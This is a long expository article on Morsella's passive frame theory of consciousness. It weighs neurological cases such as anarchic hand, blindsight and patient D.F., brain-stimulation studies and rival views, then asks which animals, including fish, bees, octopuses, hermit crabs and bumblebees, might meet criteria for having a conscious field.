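| Hidden words can't help people withstand muscle fatigue | Small studies of gripping and cycling found more effort or endurance | Weak evidence against |
| Incompatible plans affect an act together only through the conscious field | Masked stop signals and misleading arrows slowed responses | Evidence against, unless people felt the competing urge |
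| Felt strife helps people adjust their later behaviour | People adjusted after conflicts they felt, but researchers disagree about unnoticed ones | Some support |
| Response systems can't settle a conflict without consciousness | A model of the basal ganglia does so | Unnecessary in principle, but unsettled for human beings |

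## Brain evidence on whether consciousness serves action or perception

Changes in awareness, control of movement and the urge to move help to locate consciousness among the steps that lead from seeing something to acting on it. A visual mask removes a person's awareness of one picture for a fraction of a second. Brain damage can remove awareness of every shape a person looks at, or control over one hand, for years. Surgeons can create an urge to move by passing a weak current into an awake patient's brain.

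When someone reaches for a mug, unconscious processes work out its shape and position, and others later contract the right muscle fibres. In between, the person selects an action, such as picking up the mug or leaving it alone. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues describe this stage, action selection, as "neither perceptual nor motor" and hold that the conscious field exists to serve it. This claim, which Morsella also makes, is easy to misread because the contents of the field resemble perceptions, such as the look of the mug and how it would feel to lift it. The field can still serve action, just as a restaurant menu consists of descriptions of food but exists to help people order.

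If this is right, people who lose conscious contents should make worse choices about what to do, though their movements may stay skilful. Activity in perceptual parts of the brain should also matter more to experience than activity in motor parts.

### Hands that act on their own

In anarchic hand syndrome, a person's hand performs skilled acts they don't intend. The neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala and his colleagues took one such patient out to dinner. To her dismay, her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth, and later it grabbed her brother's ice cream. In utilisation behaviour, which the French neurologist François Lhermitte described in 1983, people use whatever objects are in front of them, whether or not it makes sense. For example, a patient already wearing glasses may put a second pair on over the first.

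Automatisms are acts people perform while apparently unconscious, often during an epileptic seizure. Morsella and colleagues cite cases of patients singing, writing, speaking nonsense or making pedalling movements.

In 2005, Morsella interpreted the hand disorders as a lack of communication between response systems. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues similarly describe the acts of such patients as "un-integrated". A patient may handle a tool competently but pick it up regardless of the situation.

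Tim Shallice and colleagues had already proposed a different explanation for utilisation behaviour in 1989, based on the supervisory system that he and Norman had described. In their view, the sight of a pair of glasses triggers the routine of putting them on, and the patient lacks the deliberate control that would normally stop it. Morsella thought the lack of communication was the more basic problem.

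For utilisation behaviour, Shallice's explanation seems better. The patient can see the second pair of glasses and feel the first pair on their nose, so the relevant contents are in the conscious field, but they don't stop the patient from putting on the second pair. The woman at dinner was also aware of the fish bones and of her own embarrassment. Morsella can answer that consciousness is necessary for integrated action but not sufficient, and that in these patients the hand is disconnected from the conscious field. That answer is consistent, but it means that the patients provide little evidence for his theory, because a broken connection and a broken control system would produce much the same behaviour.

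An anarchic hand might act on its own because the patient's response systems can't communicate, or because she has only lost the ability to stop it. An experimenter might be able to tell which explanation is right by counting how often the hand takes food. Hunger should make no difference to the count if the systems can't communicate, but should raise it if she has only lost the ability to stop the hand.

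Alisabeth Ayars raised a related objection in her commentary on the 2016 article. Looking at an object prepares the hand to grasp it, even in healthy people. Grabbing a stranger's belongings would usually be a bad idea, yet people don't feel a constant stream of urges to grab things. Ayars inferred that the brain must be suppressing these plans unconsciously, which passive frame theory seems to rule out. Utilisation behaviour is what one would expect if frontal damage removed this suppression, so it supports her inference. A defender of the theory could say that the preparation is too weak to count as a plan that conflicts with anything. That may be true, but the defender would then need a way to measure the preparation's strength that doesn't depend on whether people feel an urge.

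Sleep-related eating disorder is also awkward for the theory. People with this condition walk to the kitchen, find food and eat it, and often remember nothing the next morning. Opening a refrigerator to get food looks very much like an instrumental act for an incentive. However, some eat raw meat or things that aren't food, which fits the idea of un-integrated action quite well. They may also have been conscious at the time despite remembering nothing, and some sleepwalkers recall fragments of what they felt.

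### Blindsight and the search for food

People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. They report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when persuaded to guess, they can often point to a light there or say which way it is moving.

Morsella claimed that these patients can move around a room but can't seek food when hungry or water when thirsty, because seeking food requires the instrumental system and the food-intake system to work together. The claim can't be right as worded, because most of the patients are blind in only part of their visual field and can turn their heads to find food with their remaining vision. People who are completely blind find food too.

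The claim is more plausible if it is limited to objects in the blind area. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1995 that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in that area without prompting. This fits Morsella's theory, since the patient's thirst and the unseen glass don't combine to produce an action. But it would fit almost any theory, because a person who doesn't know the glass is there has no reason to reach for it.

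The nearest thing to a direct test involved a monkey named Helen. Lawrence Weiskrantz removed nearly all of her primary visual cortex in the 1960s, and Nicholas Humphrey then worked with her for years. She learned to run around obstacles and pick up small pieces of food from the floor, although she didn't seem to recognise objects by sight. If her vision was like human blindsight, she was using food she did not consciously see to guide a purposeful search. That would count against Morsella's claim, but nobody knows whether she had regained some visual experience. Morsella acknowledged that philosophers have questioned whether even human blindsight patients lack all visual experience.

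Researchers could run a fairly simple human test by placing food at random positions in a patient's blind area and asking the patient to point wherever they like. Morsella's theory implies that hungry patients should point at the food no more often than patients who have just eaten.

### A woman who could post a card

In 1988 a woman known as D.F. survived carbon monoxide poisoning, which damaged parts of her brain needed to recognise shapes. She could still see colours and textures but couldn't tell whether a line was upright or level. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and their colleagues gave her a card and showed her a slot they could set at different angles. She did badly when they asked her to hold the card at the same angle as the slot, but when they asked her to post it through, she turned her hand on the way almost as accurately as people with normal sight. She also opened her fingers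 to the right width when she picked up a block, though she couldn't use the same fingers to show how wide it was.

Goodale and Milner concluded that the brain processes vision along two routes, one towards the temporal lobe that provides conscious perception and one to the parietal lobe that guides movement without awareness. Some patients with parietal damage have the opposite problem to D.F.'s, in that they can describe an object accurately but reach for it clumsily.

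Healthy people also act accurately on things they don't see. *The biological function of consciousness* describes an experiment in which people swung a hammer at a briefly lit point. When the light appeared during a rapid eye movement, they weren't aware of seeing it, but they hit the point as quickly and accurately as when they were aware of the light.

These findings refute the idea that people consciously control the details of their movements. Morsella's theory already assigns those details to unconscious processes. D.F. knew a slot was in front of her and had consciously agreed to post the card, but she turned her wrist to the right angle without awareness.

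Two other observations fit his theory even better. D.F. grasped everyday tools skillfully, but often by the wrong part for using them. And if she had to wait two seconds after a block disappeared before showing how she would have picked it up, the gap between her fingers no longer matched its width. She apparently needed conscious vision to choose a suitable action or to act on something no longer there, but not to carry out an immediate action. Goodale and Milner have compared the two routes to a person operating a robot by remote control, where the person picks the target and the robot computes how to move.

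This is close to Morsella's view, yet he made surprisingly little use of it. In a 2005 footnote, he set aside findings of this kind as too controversial to build a theory on. The controversy has continued. In 2012 Thomas Schenk reported that D.F.'s grip became much less accurate when she couldn't feel a block where she saw one, and suggested that she had been relying on touch. Goodale's group disputed this interpretation.

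D.F. also poses a problem for the 2005 theory. Morsella wrote that the instrumental system contributes experiences such as the sense that an object calls for a firm or precise grip, and that the outputs of response systems are always conscious. But D.F. chose the width of her grip without any such experience. The later theory avoids this problem by counting grip as part of motor control, which gives the instrumental system a smaller role than Morsella first proposed.

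D.F.'s case does not settle whether consciousness is for perception or for choosing actions. She lost her conscious perception of shape, and with it the ability to make choices that depend on shape. Someone who thinks consciousness exists to provide perception would also expect this result.

### Urges produced by a current

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations and stimulate the surface of the brain to find areas they should avoid damaging. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported doing this with seven patients. When they stimulated the inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, the patients felt a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, the patients believed that they had moved or spoken, although their muscles had remained inactive. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients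 moved their mouths and limbs but firmly denied having moved.

These results suggest that activity outside the motor areas can produce the experience of an urge to move, and even of moving. This supports Morsella's view that conscious contents resemble perceptions, even when they concern action. In passive frame theory, an urge is roughly the brain's perception of a plan that is already active.

In the early 1980s, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to move whenever they felt like it and to report when they first felt the urge. Brain activity associated with preparing the movement began hundreds of milliseconds before the urge. If an urge is a perception of a plan, it should come after the plan has begun. Many people have taken the experiment to show that conscious decisions have no effect, but passive frame theory only requires the urge to arrive early enough to influence whether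 the plan goes ahead.

The premotor result is harder to reconcile with the view that people are conscious of perceptual activity. A moving arm sends perceptual signals about its position to the brain, which is why people notice when somebody else lifts their arm. The patients should therefore have felt themselves move, even though the current bypassed their intentions. The current may have disrupted these signals, but then the experiment is weaker evidence about how people experience ordinary movements.

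### The exceptions at the front of the brain

Morsella and colleagues predict from their view that activity in motor or other non-perceptual regions should never affect the conscious field unless it first affects perceptual regions. They searched the literature and found one apparent exception. In 1991 Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the pre-supplementary motor area, a region at the front of the brain that helps to prepare movements. A weak current gave patients an urge to move a part of the body, and a stronger one made the same part move.

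Morsella and colleagues explain this with corollary discharge, a copy of a movement command that the brain sends to its sensory areas. The copy helps people distinguish sensations they have caused from those they haven't, and may be why it is hard to tickle yourself. On this explanation, the current activated a plan, and a copy of the plan reached the perceptual areas, where the patients' urge arose.

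Some independent evidence suggests that the urge to move depends on parietal areas. In 2004 Angela Sirigu and colleagues reported that people with parietal damage could say when they had started to move but not when they had first intended to.

But the search missed some exceptions. In 1998 Fried's own group reported that stimulating a nearby frontal area made a 16-year-old girl laugh and feel amused. She attributed her amusement to whatever was around her, including the people in the room. In 2013 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated part of the frontal midline in two patients, who felt that a challenge was coming and felt determined to get through it. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues still mention only the 1991 case in their 2024 article.

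A defender can say that signals from these areas also reached perceptual areas before the patients felt anything. Since nearly all brain regions are connected to others, a defender could say the same of any exception. Researchers could test the explanation by stimulating the pre-supplementary motor area while temporarily suppressing the parietal areas that supposedly receive those signals. If patients still felt the urge, the explanation would be wrong.

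### Scanning people who intend to move both ways

In 2013, Jeremy Gray, John Bargh and Morsella published a brain-scanning version of the 2009 finger experiment. They first trained the participants to notice and rate the urge to make a mistake in the Stroop task, so that everyone would rate the same sort of feeling. The participants then rated their feelings in the scanner while holding compatible or clashing intentions.

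The researchers looked for activity that rose and fell with the ratings in brain areas involved in urges and in frontal areas involved in self-control. The ratings were most clearly linked to activity in the left postcentral gyrus, which registers touch and body position on the right side. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige describe this as limited support for Morsella's theory and note that there was no clear sign of executive control.

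The location fits the theory, since a feeling of conflict seems to accompany activity in a sensory area. It fits a more mundane explanation equally well, because this strip would also register any tension in opposing muscles. Recording muscle activity during the scan could have helped rule this out. The lack of a frontal effect is also weak evidence, because a study of 14 people can easily miss one.

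In *Comparing the Neural Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Control*, Jiang, Bailey and colleagues (2016) scanned 24 people during a version of the Stroop task. A network of frontal and parietal areas responded to conflict whether or not people were aware of the words that caused it. This makes the frontal areas look less closely tied to what people feel, which supports Morsella's view of where felt conflict arises. But it also shows that the brain can respond to conflict without consciousness of its source.

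### The sensorium hypothesis

"Sensorium" is an old word for the parts of the brain and body that deal with sensation. According to the nineteenth-century sensorium hypothesis, people are conscious of perceptual activity but not of motor activity. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, at first believed that people could feel the commands going out to their muscles. William James insisted that nobody could find such a feeling by introspection, and Wundt later gave up the idea.

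For example, saying "hello" aloud, dreaming of saying it and hearing a friend say it are similar experiences, because each includes the sound of the word. Only saying it aloud involves moving the tongue and lips, and the speaker doesn't experience the commands that move them. People often don't know exactly which words they will use until they hear themselves say them, aloud or silently.

Evidence about the frontal lobes mostly fits the hypothesis. Frontal lobotomy was once a common psychiatric operation, and Morsella and colleagues note that nobody reported it leaving patients unable to be conscious. Parts of the frontal lobes are also less active during dreams, which can still be vivid. However, studies of patients in a vegetative state suggest that signals from the frontal lobes may be necessary for any consciousness.

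A large recent experiment did not resolve the matter. The Cogitate consortium tested two theories' rival predictions about the front and back of the brain in 256 people, after supporters of both theories had agreed on what would count as failure. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige report that the experiment found neither the predicted burst of frontal activity when pictures disappeared nor the predicted sustained synchrony at the back of the brain.

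Morsella and colleagues point out a weakness in their own evidence. Most brain stimulation that changes experience involves areas that researchers call perceptual, but researchers first labelled those areas partly by stimulating them and asking people what they experienced, so this pattern is unsurprising. The label can also be loose, since many researchers would say that the parietal areas in Desmurget's study help to plan movements.

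The hypothesis is also vague about where in the brain consciousness arises. Perceptual circuits exist in the cortex and in older structures beneath it, so the hypothesis is compatible with Merker's view that consciousness depends mainly on the upper brainstem. Some of the authors' remarks favour early sensory areas of the cortex, but Bruce Bridgeman's commentary gives a reason to doubt this. Every time the eyes jump, activity in the primary visual cortex shifts with the image on the retina, but the world seems to stay still, so what people see can't simply be the activity in that area.

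### Why study smell?

Most research on consciousness concerns vision, which involves dozens of brain areas. Morsella and colleagues prefer smell because its anatomy is simpler. Signals from the eyes and ears pass through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, on their way to the cortex. Signals from the nose go straight to an old type of cortex with about half the usual number of layers. Smell also complicates experiments less. People may daydream in pictures or get a tune stuck in their head during an experiment, but they rarely imagine a smell by accident and can't easily rehearse one to keep it in mind.

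This simplicity lets researchers rule out some candidates. Morsella and colleagues found no case in which damage to the thalamus or to the insula, a fold of cortex that also receives smell signals, had abolished the sense of smell. Two patients lost it completely after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. Morsella's group therefore proposes that the cortex alone can produce the experience of a smell, and invites others to disprove this.

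Their evidence is mixed, because patients in another study had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and could still detect smells normally. Complete loss of a sense is also a crude measure, since a person who can't detect an odour may have lost the unconscious processing of it as well as the experience, so the missing experience can't be attributed to the damaged area. Cases of "blindsmell", in which people deny smelling anything but can still tell some odours apart, would be more informative. In their commentary, Jonathan de Vries and Lawrence Ward link such cases to damage in the orbitofrontal cortex or part of the thalamus. They suspect that smell and vision may involve two different types of consciousness, in which case the simpler one might reveal little about the other.

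The orbitofrontal cortex, which helps process smell, is in the frontal lobe. The sensorium hypothesis therefore has to tie consciousness to perceptual areas anywhere in the brain, not just those at the back.

Elizabeth Franz objected that smell is a strange model for a theory about action. People can respond to a light or a sound within 200 to 300 milliseconds, but she cites an average of about 1.5 seconds for a smell. Smelling is also interrupted between sniffs, while vision seems continuous. Her objection seems fair if the aim is to learn how consciousness guides quick choices, but it matters less for identifying which brain regions are necessary for a conscious content.

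### The case for perception

Moshe Gur, who studies vision, thought that Morsella and colleagues had mistaken a minor role of consciousness for its main one. Before the creature in the cave can flee from smoke, it has to understand that its body is separate from the cave, that some patches of light are the edges of an opening, and that the opening leads outside. Gur argued that this understanding forms in consciousness before the creature considers what to do. People can see where each of a handful of dots is and, at the same moment, the shape they form together. He considered this ability to see the details and the whole at once to be the real achievement of conscious perception.

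He added that people handle many conflicts over action without consciousness. A daydreaming driver may travel ten kilometres, changing lanes and adjusting speed, and afterwards remember only the daydream.

Zhicheng Lin made a similar case from the lack of evidence for unconscious understanding. Anyone who looks at Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* sees a village under a night sky, but no experiment has shown that people can unconsciously understand a scene like that. Lin suggested that consciousness makes its contents stand out by helping people focus their attention on them.

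A driver who can't remember a lane change may still have been conscious of it at the time, which weakens the driving example. Morsella and colleagues can also partly answer Gur's main argument. The McGurk effect shows that the brain can combine information from different senses before anything becomes conscious, so it might likewise assemble the cave opening before the opening appears in the conscious field. But the McGurk effect involves only a single syllable. If people never understand a whole scene unconsciously, it is harder to argue that consciousness contributes nothing to understanding it.

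Finding a kind of perceptual understanding that needs consciousness but has no bearing on what anyone might do would help decide whether consciousness serves action or perception. Morsella's theory makes such a case hard to find, because he counts any content that could ever influence a choice as relevant to action. Seeing a village at night, for example, could influence where a traveller goes. Both sides can therefore accept most of the same findings, and they disagree mainly about which function evolved first.

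### Does consciousness help to control action at all?

In *Dancing in the dark*, Hommel (2013) argues that nobody has shown that consciousness has any causal role in controlling action. People know very little about how they perform their own actions, and stimuli they don't consciously perceive can redirect a reaching hand or stop a planned response. He also makes the timing objection he later raised with Wiers.

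The first of these points is already part of passive frame theory, which attributes muscle control to unconscious processes. Hommel's argument about causes is a bigger problem for the theory. Suppose that a signal in the brain needs a strength of 5 before a person can either report it or use it to guide a difficult choice. If a mask reduces the signal from 7 to 3, the person can do neither. The two failures occur together, but neither causes the other. To show that consciousness matters, an experimenter would have to remove the experience while leaving the signal just as strong, and show that people then control their actions less well. Hommel knew of no experiment that had done this.

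D.F. comes fairly close. Her brain clearly received good information about the slot's angle, because she used it to post the card, but she couldn't use the same information to match or describe the angle. Her deficit therefore isn't a general loss of signal strength. However, Hommel could reply that the injury destroyed the route by which the information would have reached her other abilities. The injury would then explain both her lack of experience and her poor choices.

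He also doubts that the few abilities associated with awareness are voluntary. People tend to slow down after a mistake and concentrate harder after a conflict. Researchers often call these changes strategic, but they may be automatic learning, because in a study he cites, the effects of earlier conflicts on people's performance did not depend on what they expected to happen next. He suggests that consciousness may instead be useful because people can talk about what they are conscious of, for example to announce plans, give instructions or discuss what went wrong.

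Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Control over Action*, replies that arguments like these are overblown, even though unconscious processes contribute a great deal to action. A more specific reply is that Hommel drew mostly on tasks in which people press buttons hundreds of times in quick succession, which is very different from holding one's breath. In their 2016 commentary, Hommel and Wiers accept that a conscious craving can strongly affect an addict over seconds or minutes. They think this reflects poorly on conscious control, since the craving works against what the person wants in the long run. But Morsella's theory requires conscious urges to influence what people do, not to benefit them. Craving appears to be an example of such influence, unless the effect comes entirely from the brain activity behind the craving rather than from the conscious experience of it.

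Prinz's objection that experience and action control are different kinds of thing applies to the brain evidence too. Even if researchers found the area whose activity accompanies every felt urge, they would still have to explain why that activity involves a feeling. Passive frame theory could nevertheless be right about which stage of processing people are conscious of.

### Thinking ahead

Masicampo and Baumeister (2013), in *Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions*, argue that conscious thought influences action indirectly, mainly by helping people with acts they will perform later. People replay an argument to work out what they should have said, or imagine how much they would regret a purchase. They can share these thoughts with others, who may spot a mistake.

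The evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to think about different things and then observe their behaviour. For instance, people who make specific plans are more likely to reach their goals, and athletes who practise a skill in their imagination improve almost as much as those who practise it physically. *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action*, a later article by Baumeister and other colleagues, argues that Libet's experiment removed the very thing conscious thought is good for, because he told people not to plan their movements.

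Random assignment shows that the instructions changed people's behaviour, but not that the conscious thoughts did, so an epiphenomenalist can accept these results as easily as Morsella's.

The two views conflict less than the title of the 2013 article suggests. Masicampo and Baumeister distinguish conscious thought, which they consider largely unique to humans, from the simpler awareness of sensations and feelings that humans share with most animals. They adopt Morsella's explanation for the simpler awareness and extend it by proposing that conscious thought lets people settle conflicts that come from society and culture.

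Masicampo and Baumeister disagree with passive frame theory about whether thinking happens in consciousness. They argue that the unconscious mind can process single words but needs conscious thought to combine them into sentences and reach new conclusions. The two theories can both be right about the same person, because they explain different parts of her behavior. A diver who decides on the boat to turn back once her air runs low is using conscious thought in Baumeister's sense. When she later feels the urge to breathe and keeps swimming, she is in the situation Morsella set out to explain.

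## Which animals and machines would qualify

Morsella's evidence comes from people, who can report what they feel, so applying his theory to any other creature requires a further inference. For example, a human diver who holds their breath for two minutes can report a growing urge to breathe, but a Weddell seal, which often holds its breath for twenty minutes or more, cannot.

In 2005 Morsella limited the theory to human beings and left open whether any other species has conscious states. The creature in the cave was an imaginary mammal, stipulated to be conscious. When the psychologist David Rosenbaum asked about real animals in 2016, Morsella and colleagues replied that it was premature to apply passive frame theory to them. Two species can do the same thing by different means, as when one finds an object by sight and another by echolocation, so breath-holding might work quite differently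 in a seal and a diver. Morsella and colleagues did suggest starting comparisons between species with smell, the sense that has changed least across the vertebrates.

### The 2024 criteria

In 2024, Heredia Cedillo and colleagues described how a researcher might infer that another creature is conscious. The researcher first defines consciousness, then finds out what separates conscious from unconscious processes in humans, and only then considers other creatures. Someone who accepts passive frame theory would look for integrated action, which Heredia Cedillo and colleagues treat as necessary but not sufficient for inferring that a creature has a conscious field.

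Integrated action isn't sufficient for consciousness. The theory holds that people can't produce it without consciousness, but that claim is about the human brain as it happened to evolve. Another branch of the animal kingdom may have evolved a different way to combine inclinations.

The criterion that integrated action is necessary makes sense only as a minimum standard of evidence for inferring consciousness from behaviour. A completely paralysed person performs no integrated actions but may be wide awake, and an animal that never acts this way might still feel something.

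How strongly integrated action suggests a conscious field depends on ancestry. Biologists call a trait homologous if two species inherited it from a common ancestor, as belugas and sperm whales probably did with echolocation, and analogous if it evolved separately in each, as flight did in birds and bats. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues hold that integrated action in a chimpanzee would strongly suggest a conscious field, because it is simpler to suppose that chimpanzees and people inherited one mechanism than that each evolved its own mechanism with the same result.

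Chimpanzees do seem to act this way. In several parts of Africa they dip sticks among army ants, which bite hard, and eat the ants that climb up. At Bossou in Guinea, they tend to use longer sticks for the more aggressive kinds. In a person, Morsella would say that the food-intake, tissue-damage and instrumental systems were jointly influencing this act. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues advise caution even with chimpanzees, because fairly close relatives, such as the hippopotamus and the beluga, can differ a great deal.

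A calculation with made-up numbers shows why ancestry matters so much. Suppose an animal is initially as likely as not to have a conscious field, and an animal with one has a 90% chance of showing integrated action. If an animal without a field has only a 10% chance of showing it, then seeing integrated action raises the probability of a field from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If other mechanisms can easily produce the behaviour, so that an animal without a field has a 60% chance of showing it, the probability rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. A low chance of integrated action without a field seems reasonable for a chimpanzee, whose brain is so much like ours, but nobody knows what figure to use for a bee.

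### A fish, a bee and an octopus

Heredia Cedillo and colleagues didn't assess any of these three animals, but the fish is the best candidate by their criteria. Fish and human beings inherited skeletal muscle and the basic plan of the brain from a common ancestor. Fish also have systems that compete for the same muscles, since most fish use the mouth both to feed and to pump water over the gills. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes experiments in which fish traded off avoiding electric shocks against getting food or staying near a companion.

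However, a species can inherit a behaviour while the mechanism that produces it changes. The ancestor we share with fish may have combined its inclinations unconsciously, perhaps through the basal ganglia, and the conscious field may have appeared much later, in mammals. An early origin is more likely if Merker is right that consciousness depends mainly on the upper brainstem, which is very old. Whether a fish qualifies therefore depends partly on where the field arises in the human brain, which is still unsettled in passive frame theory.

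The last ancestor that people shared with bees and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Any integrated action in those animals is therefore almost certainly analogous to ours, meaning that it evolved separately. In such cases Heredia Cedillo and colleagues ask for more evidence, including evidence about the physical basis of the ability. That is hard to provide because nobody knows the physical basis of the conscious field in people, so a researcher who had mapped every neuron in a bee still wouldn't know what to look for.

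Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) argue in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* that researchers need a well-defined account of what consciousness does to study separately evolved forms of it rigorously. Passive frame theory offers such an account, but Heredia Cedillo and colleagues give up much of this advantage by also requiring the right physical basis, so an octopus could do everything the theory assigns to consciousness and still not qualify.

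The octopus is a difficult case for another reason. Most of its neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm can still make reaching movements. An arm may therefore settle much of the competition over its own movements without the brain. If an octopus has a shared field, the field might matter only for acts that involve the whole animal.

### Does it have to be skeletal muscle?

Rosenbaum had asked whether Morsella and colleagues thought that octopuses and sea slugs lacked consciousness, since neither has skeletal muscle. Octopuses can learn their way around, mimic other animals and learn by watching one another, and even a sea slug selects its responses based on experience.

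They answered by repeating Morsella's 2005 point that the competition between encapsulated systems matters, not the muscle itself. This corrects a misunderstanding of the theory but doesn't answer Rosenbaum's question about whether an octopus is conscious.

The exchange shows that PRISM can be read in two ways. On a literal reading, a system's outputs are conscious only if it competes for skeletal muscle. On a functional reading, several encapsulated systems must compete to control a part of the body, but it can be any part. Morsella and colleagues' reply clearly favours the functional reading.

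Taken literally, PRISM (parallel responses into skeletal muscle) is hard to apply even to anatomy, because "skeletal" might mean either attached to a skeleton or striated, which refers to the banded look of skeletal muscle under a microscope. Rosenbaum used the two terms interchangeably. An octopus has no skeleton, but most of its arm muscle is striated in a slanting pattern. A bee's muscles pull on an external skeleton, and even its gut muscle is striated. Striation therefore doesn't separate walking from digestion in a bee, although that sort of contrast led Morsella to PRISM.

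| Animal | Literal reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Qualifies | Qualifies, assuming its bodily needs are organised much like ours |
| Fish | Qualifies | Qualifies if its systems for food, air and safety are encapsulated |
| Bee | Qualifies if an external skeleton counts | Qualifies if its systems for food and safety are encapsulated |
| Octopus | Qualifies only if striated muscle is enough | Qualifies if its systems for air and escape are encapsulated |
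| Sea slug | Probably doesn't qualify, since most of its muscle is smooth | Doubtful, since a few connected reflexes may explain its choices |

An animal qualifies in this sense just by facing the problem that consciousness solves in people. It might have solved that problem without consciousness.

The octopus is a good candidate on the functional reading because it uses the same muscular mantle to pump water over its gills and to jet away from danger, so breathing and escape compete for one part of the body. But the human pupil also responds to several influences, as Morsella and colleagues acknowledge, and people don't feel them compete. To count the mantle but not the pupil, a researcher has to know which influences come from encapsulated systems. For humans, Morsella could at least start from textbook bodily needs and what people say about them. For an octopus, the researcher would have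 to show experimentally that, for instance, a shortage of oxygen doesn't change its fear of a predator.

### When the muscles can't move

People remain conscious when they are paralysed, which may seem strange if consciousness is for skeletal muscle. Morsella and colleagues raise this objection and compare consciousness to a car's navigation system, which can keep working when the transmission is broken. They also mention phantom limbs, in which people feel an arm or leg they no longer have.

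The comparison is fair because the theory concerns what consciousness evolved to do, and chronic engagement doesn't depend on whether the person can act. This fits well with a 1990 experiment in which Robert Banzett and colleagues gave volunteers on a ventilator a drug that completely paralysed their muscles, then raised the carbon dioxide in their blood. The volunteers still felt air hunger, so the urge to breathe evidently doesn't depend on the diaphragm being able to respond, and it can't just be the sensation of straining muscles.

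People are also conscious in dreams, while they lie still. The most vivid dreams tend to come in REM sleep, when the brain blocks most signals from the senses and paralyses nearly all the skeletal muscles except those used for eye movement and breathing. In her commentary on the 2016 article, Helene Porte observed that dreams are nevertheless full of action. She quoted a 1984 report in which the dreamer sings "hello", leaps almost to the top of a very high room, feels queasy and afraid, and decides there is nothing to do but wait for the fall.

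Porte suggested that low-level circuits for movement supply much of this content, and that it enters the conscious field as automatically as a smell does in waking life. She doubted that the field serves any action during REM sleep, and left open whether it has any function then. This is compatible with chronic engagement, since a field that runs continuously will sometimes run without a purpose. Some evidence also suggests that dream contents keep their links with action. People with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who lack the usual paralysis, punch and kick as though acting out their dreams.

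Deep sleep is harder to explain. Morsella compared the conscious field to the kidneys, which filter blood all night, but people woken from deep sleep often report no experience, so something must switch the field off, or nearly off. Oddly, the field seems to run during REM sleep, when the muscles are paralysed, and to stop in deep sleep, when they aren't. This pattern could have causes specific to sleep, but the idea that the field is chronically engaged doesn't predict it.

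### Crabs that stay in their shells

Experiments on motivational trade-offs are the closest animal research comes to the case of a person holding on to a hot plate. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) defines these trade-offs as flexible decisions that take conflicting motivations into account. Some behaviour only looks like this. For example, a parasitoid wasp must at some point stop laying eggs in one patch of hosts and look for another. Some species seem to follow a fixed rule, shaped by natural selection, in which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts they have met, so the wasp doesn't have to weigh staying against leaving.

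Laboratory rats provide a clearer case. Michel Cabanac and a colleague made thirsty rats cross a tunnel to reach a drink, and varied the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. The rats drank a little more with each increase in warmth or sweetness, and the researchers could predict how much the rats would drink at untested combinations.

In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel studied the trade-off hermit crabs make between escaping electric shocks and keeping a preferred shell. The crabs live in empty sea snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes how the researchers fitted shells to give small shocks to the crab's abdomen and slowly raised the voltage. Crabs in preferred and less preferred shells first flinched at about the same voltage. But *Changing priorities about protective shelters* reports that they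 abandoned the less preferred shells at about 15 volts and the preferred ones at 17.7. In a second experiment, the researchers gave ten equal shocks at 20-second intervals, and more crabs left the less preferred shells.

Other experiments found that crabs were less likely to leave their shells if the water smelled of a predator. Brown and Birch add that, for the next 24 hours, shocked crabs that stayed in their shells were readier to investigate another shell and move into it. These results are hard to explain as a reflex, which should be the same whatever shell the crab is in.

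The flinch makes this experiment especially relevant to Morsella's theory. If a good shell had dulled the shock, the crabs in good shells should probably have flinched later too. They didn't, so the signal seems to have arrived at full strength but had less effect on whether they left. Encapsulation would produce roughly this pattern. Separate circuits for the flinch and the decision to leave would also produce it, so the result isn't evidence that the crabs felt two inclinations.

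Trade-offs between avoiding shocks and avoiding light seem weaker, at least by one measure. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, the brightness outside a shelter had no significant effect on whether shore crabs left it.

### Bees and hot feeders

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested 41 bees from eight colonies. Each bee could drink from four feeders. Two, marked with one colour, always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two, marked with a second colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. All the feeders started at room temperature, and then the researchers heated the two that always held 40% to 55 °C.

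When all four feeders held the same solution, heating some of them reduced their share of the bees' feeds from half to about 30%. The bees seem to have disliked the heat without finding it unbearable. They used the hot feeders more when the alternatives held weaker solutions. Heat made them more sensitive to the quality of the alternative, though this key difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.039, from 32 bees).

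The bees learned to choose by colour or position. Between the first and last foraging trips, the average number of times a bee landed on a feeder without drinking fell from 2.45 to 1.09. Brown and Birch describe a follow-up in which ten bees chose in the same pattern when the feeders were empty, so the bees must have relied on memory.

Brown and Birch see this use of memory as strengthening the evidence for sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. But it makes the experiment a less direct test of Morsella's theory, because a bee that remembers the heat and flies elsewhere is like a person who decides not to pick up a hot plate, while the crab that stays in its shell through repeated shocks is more like someone already carrying one.

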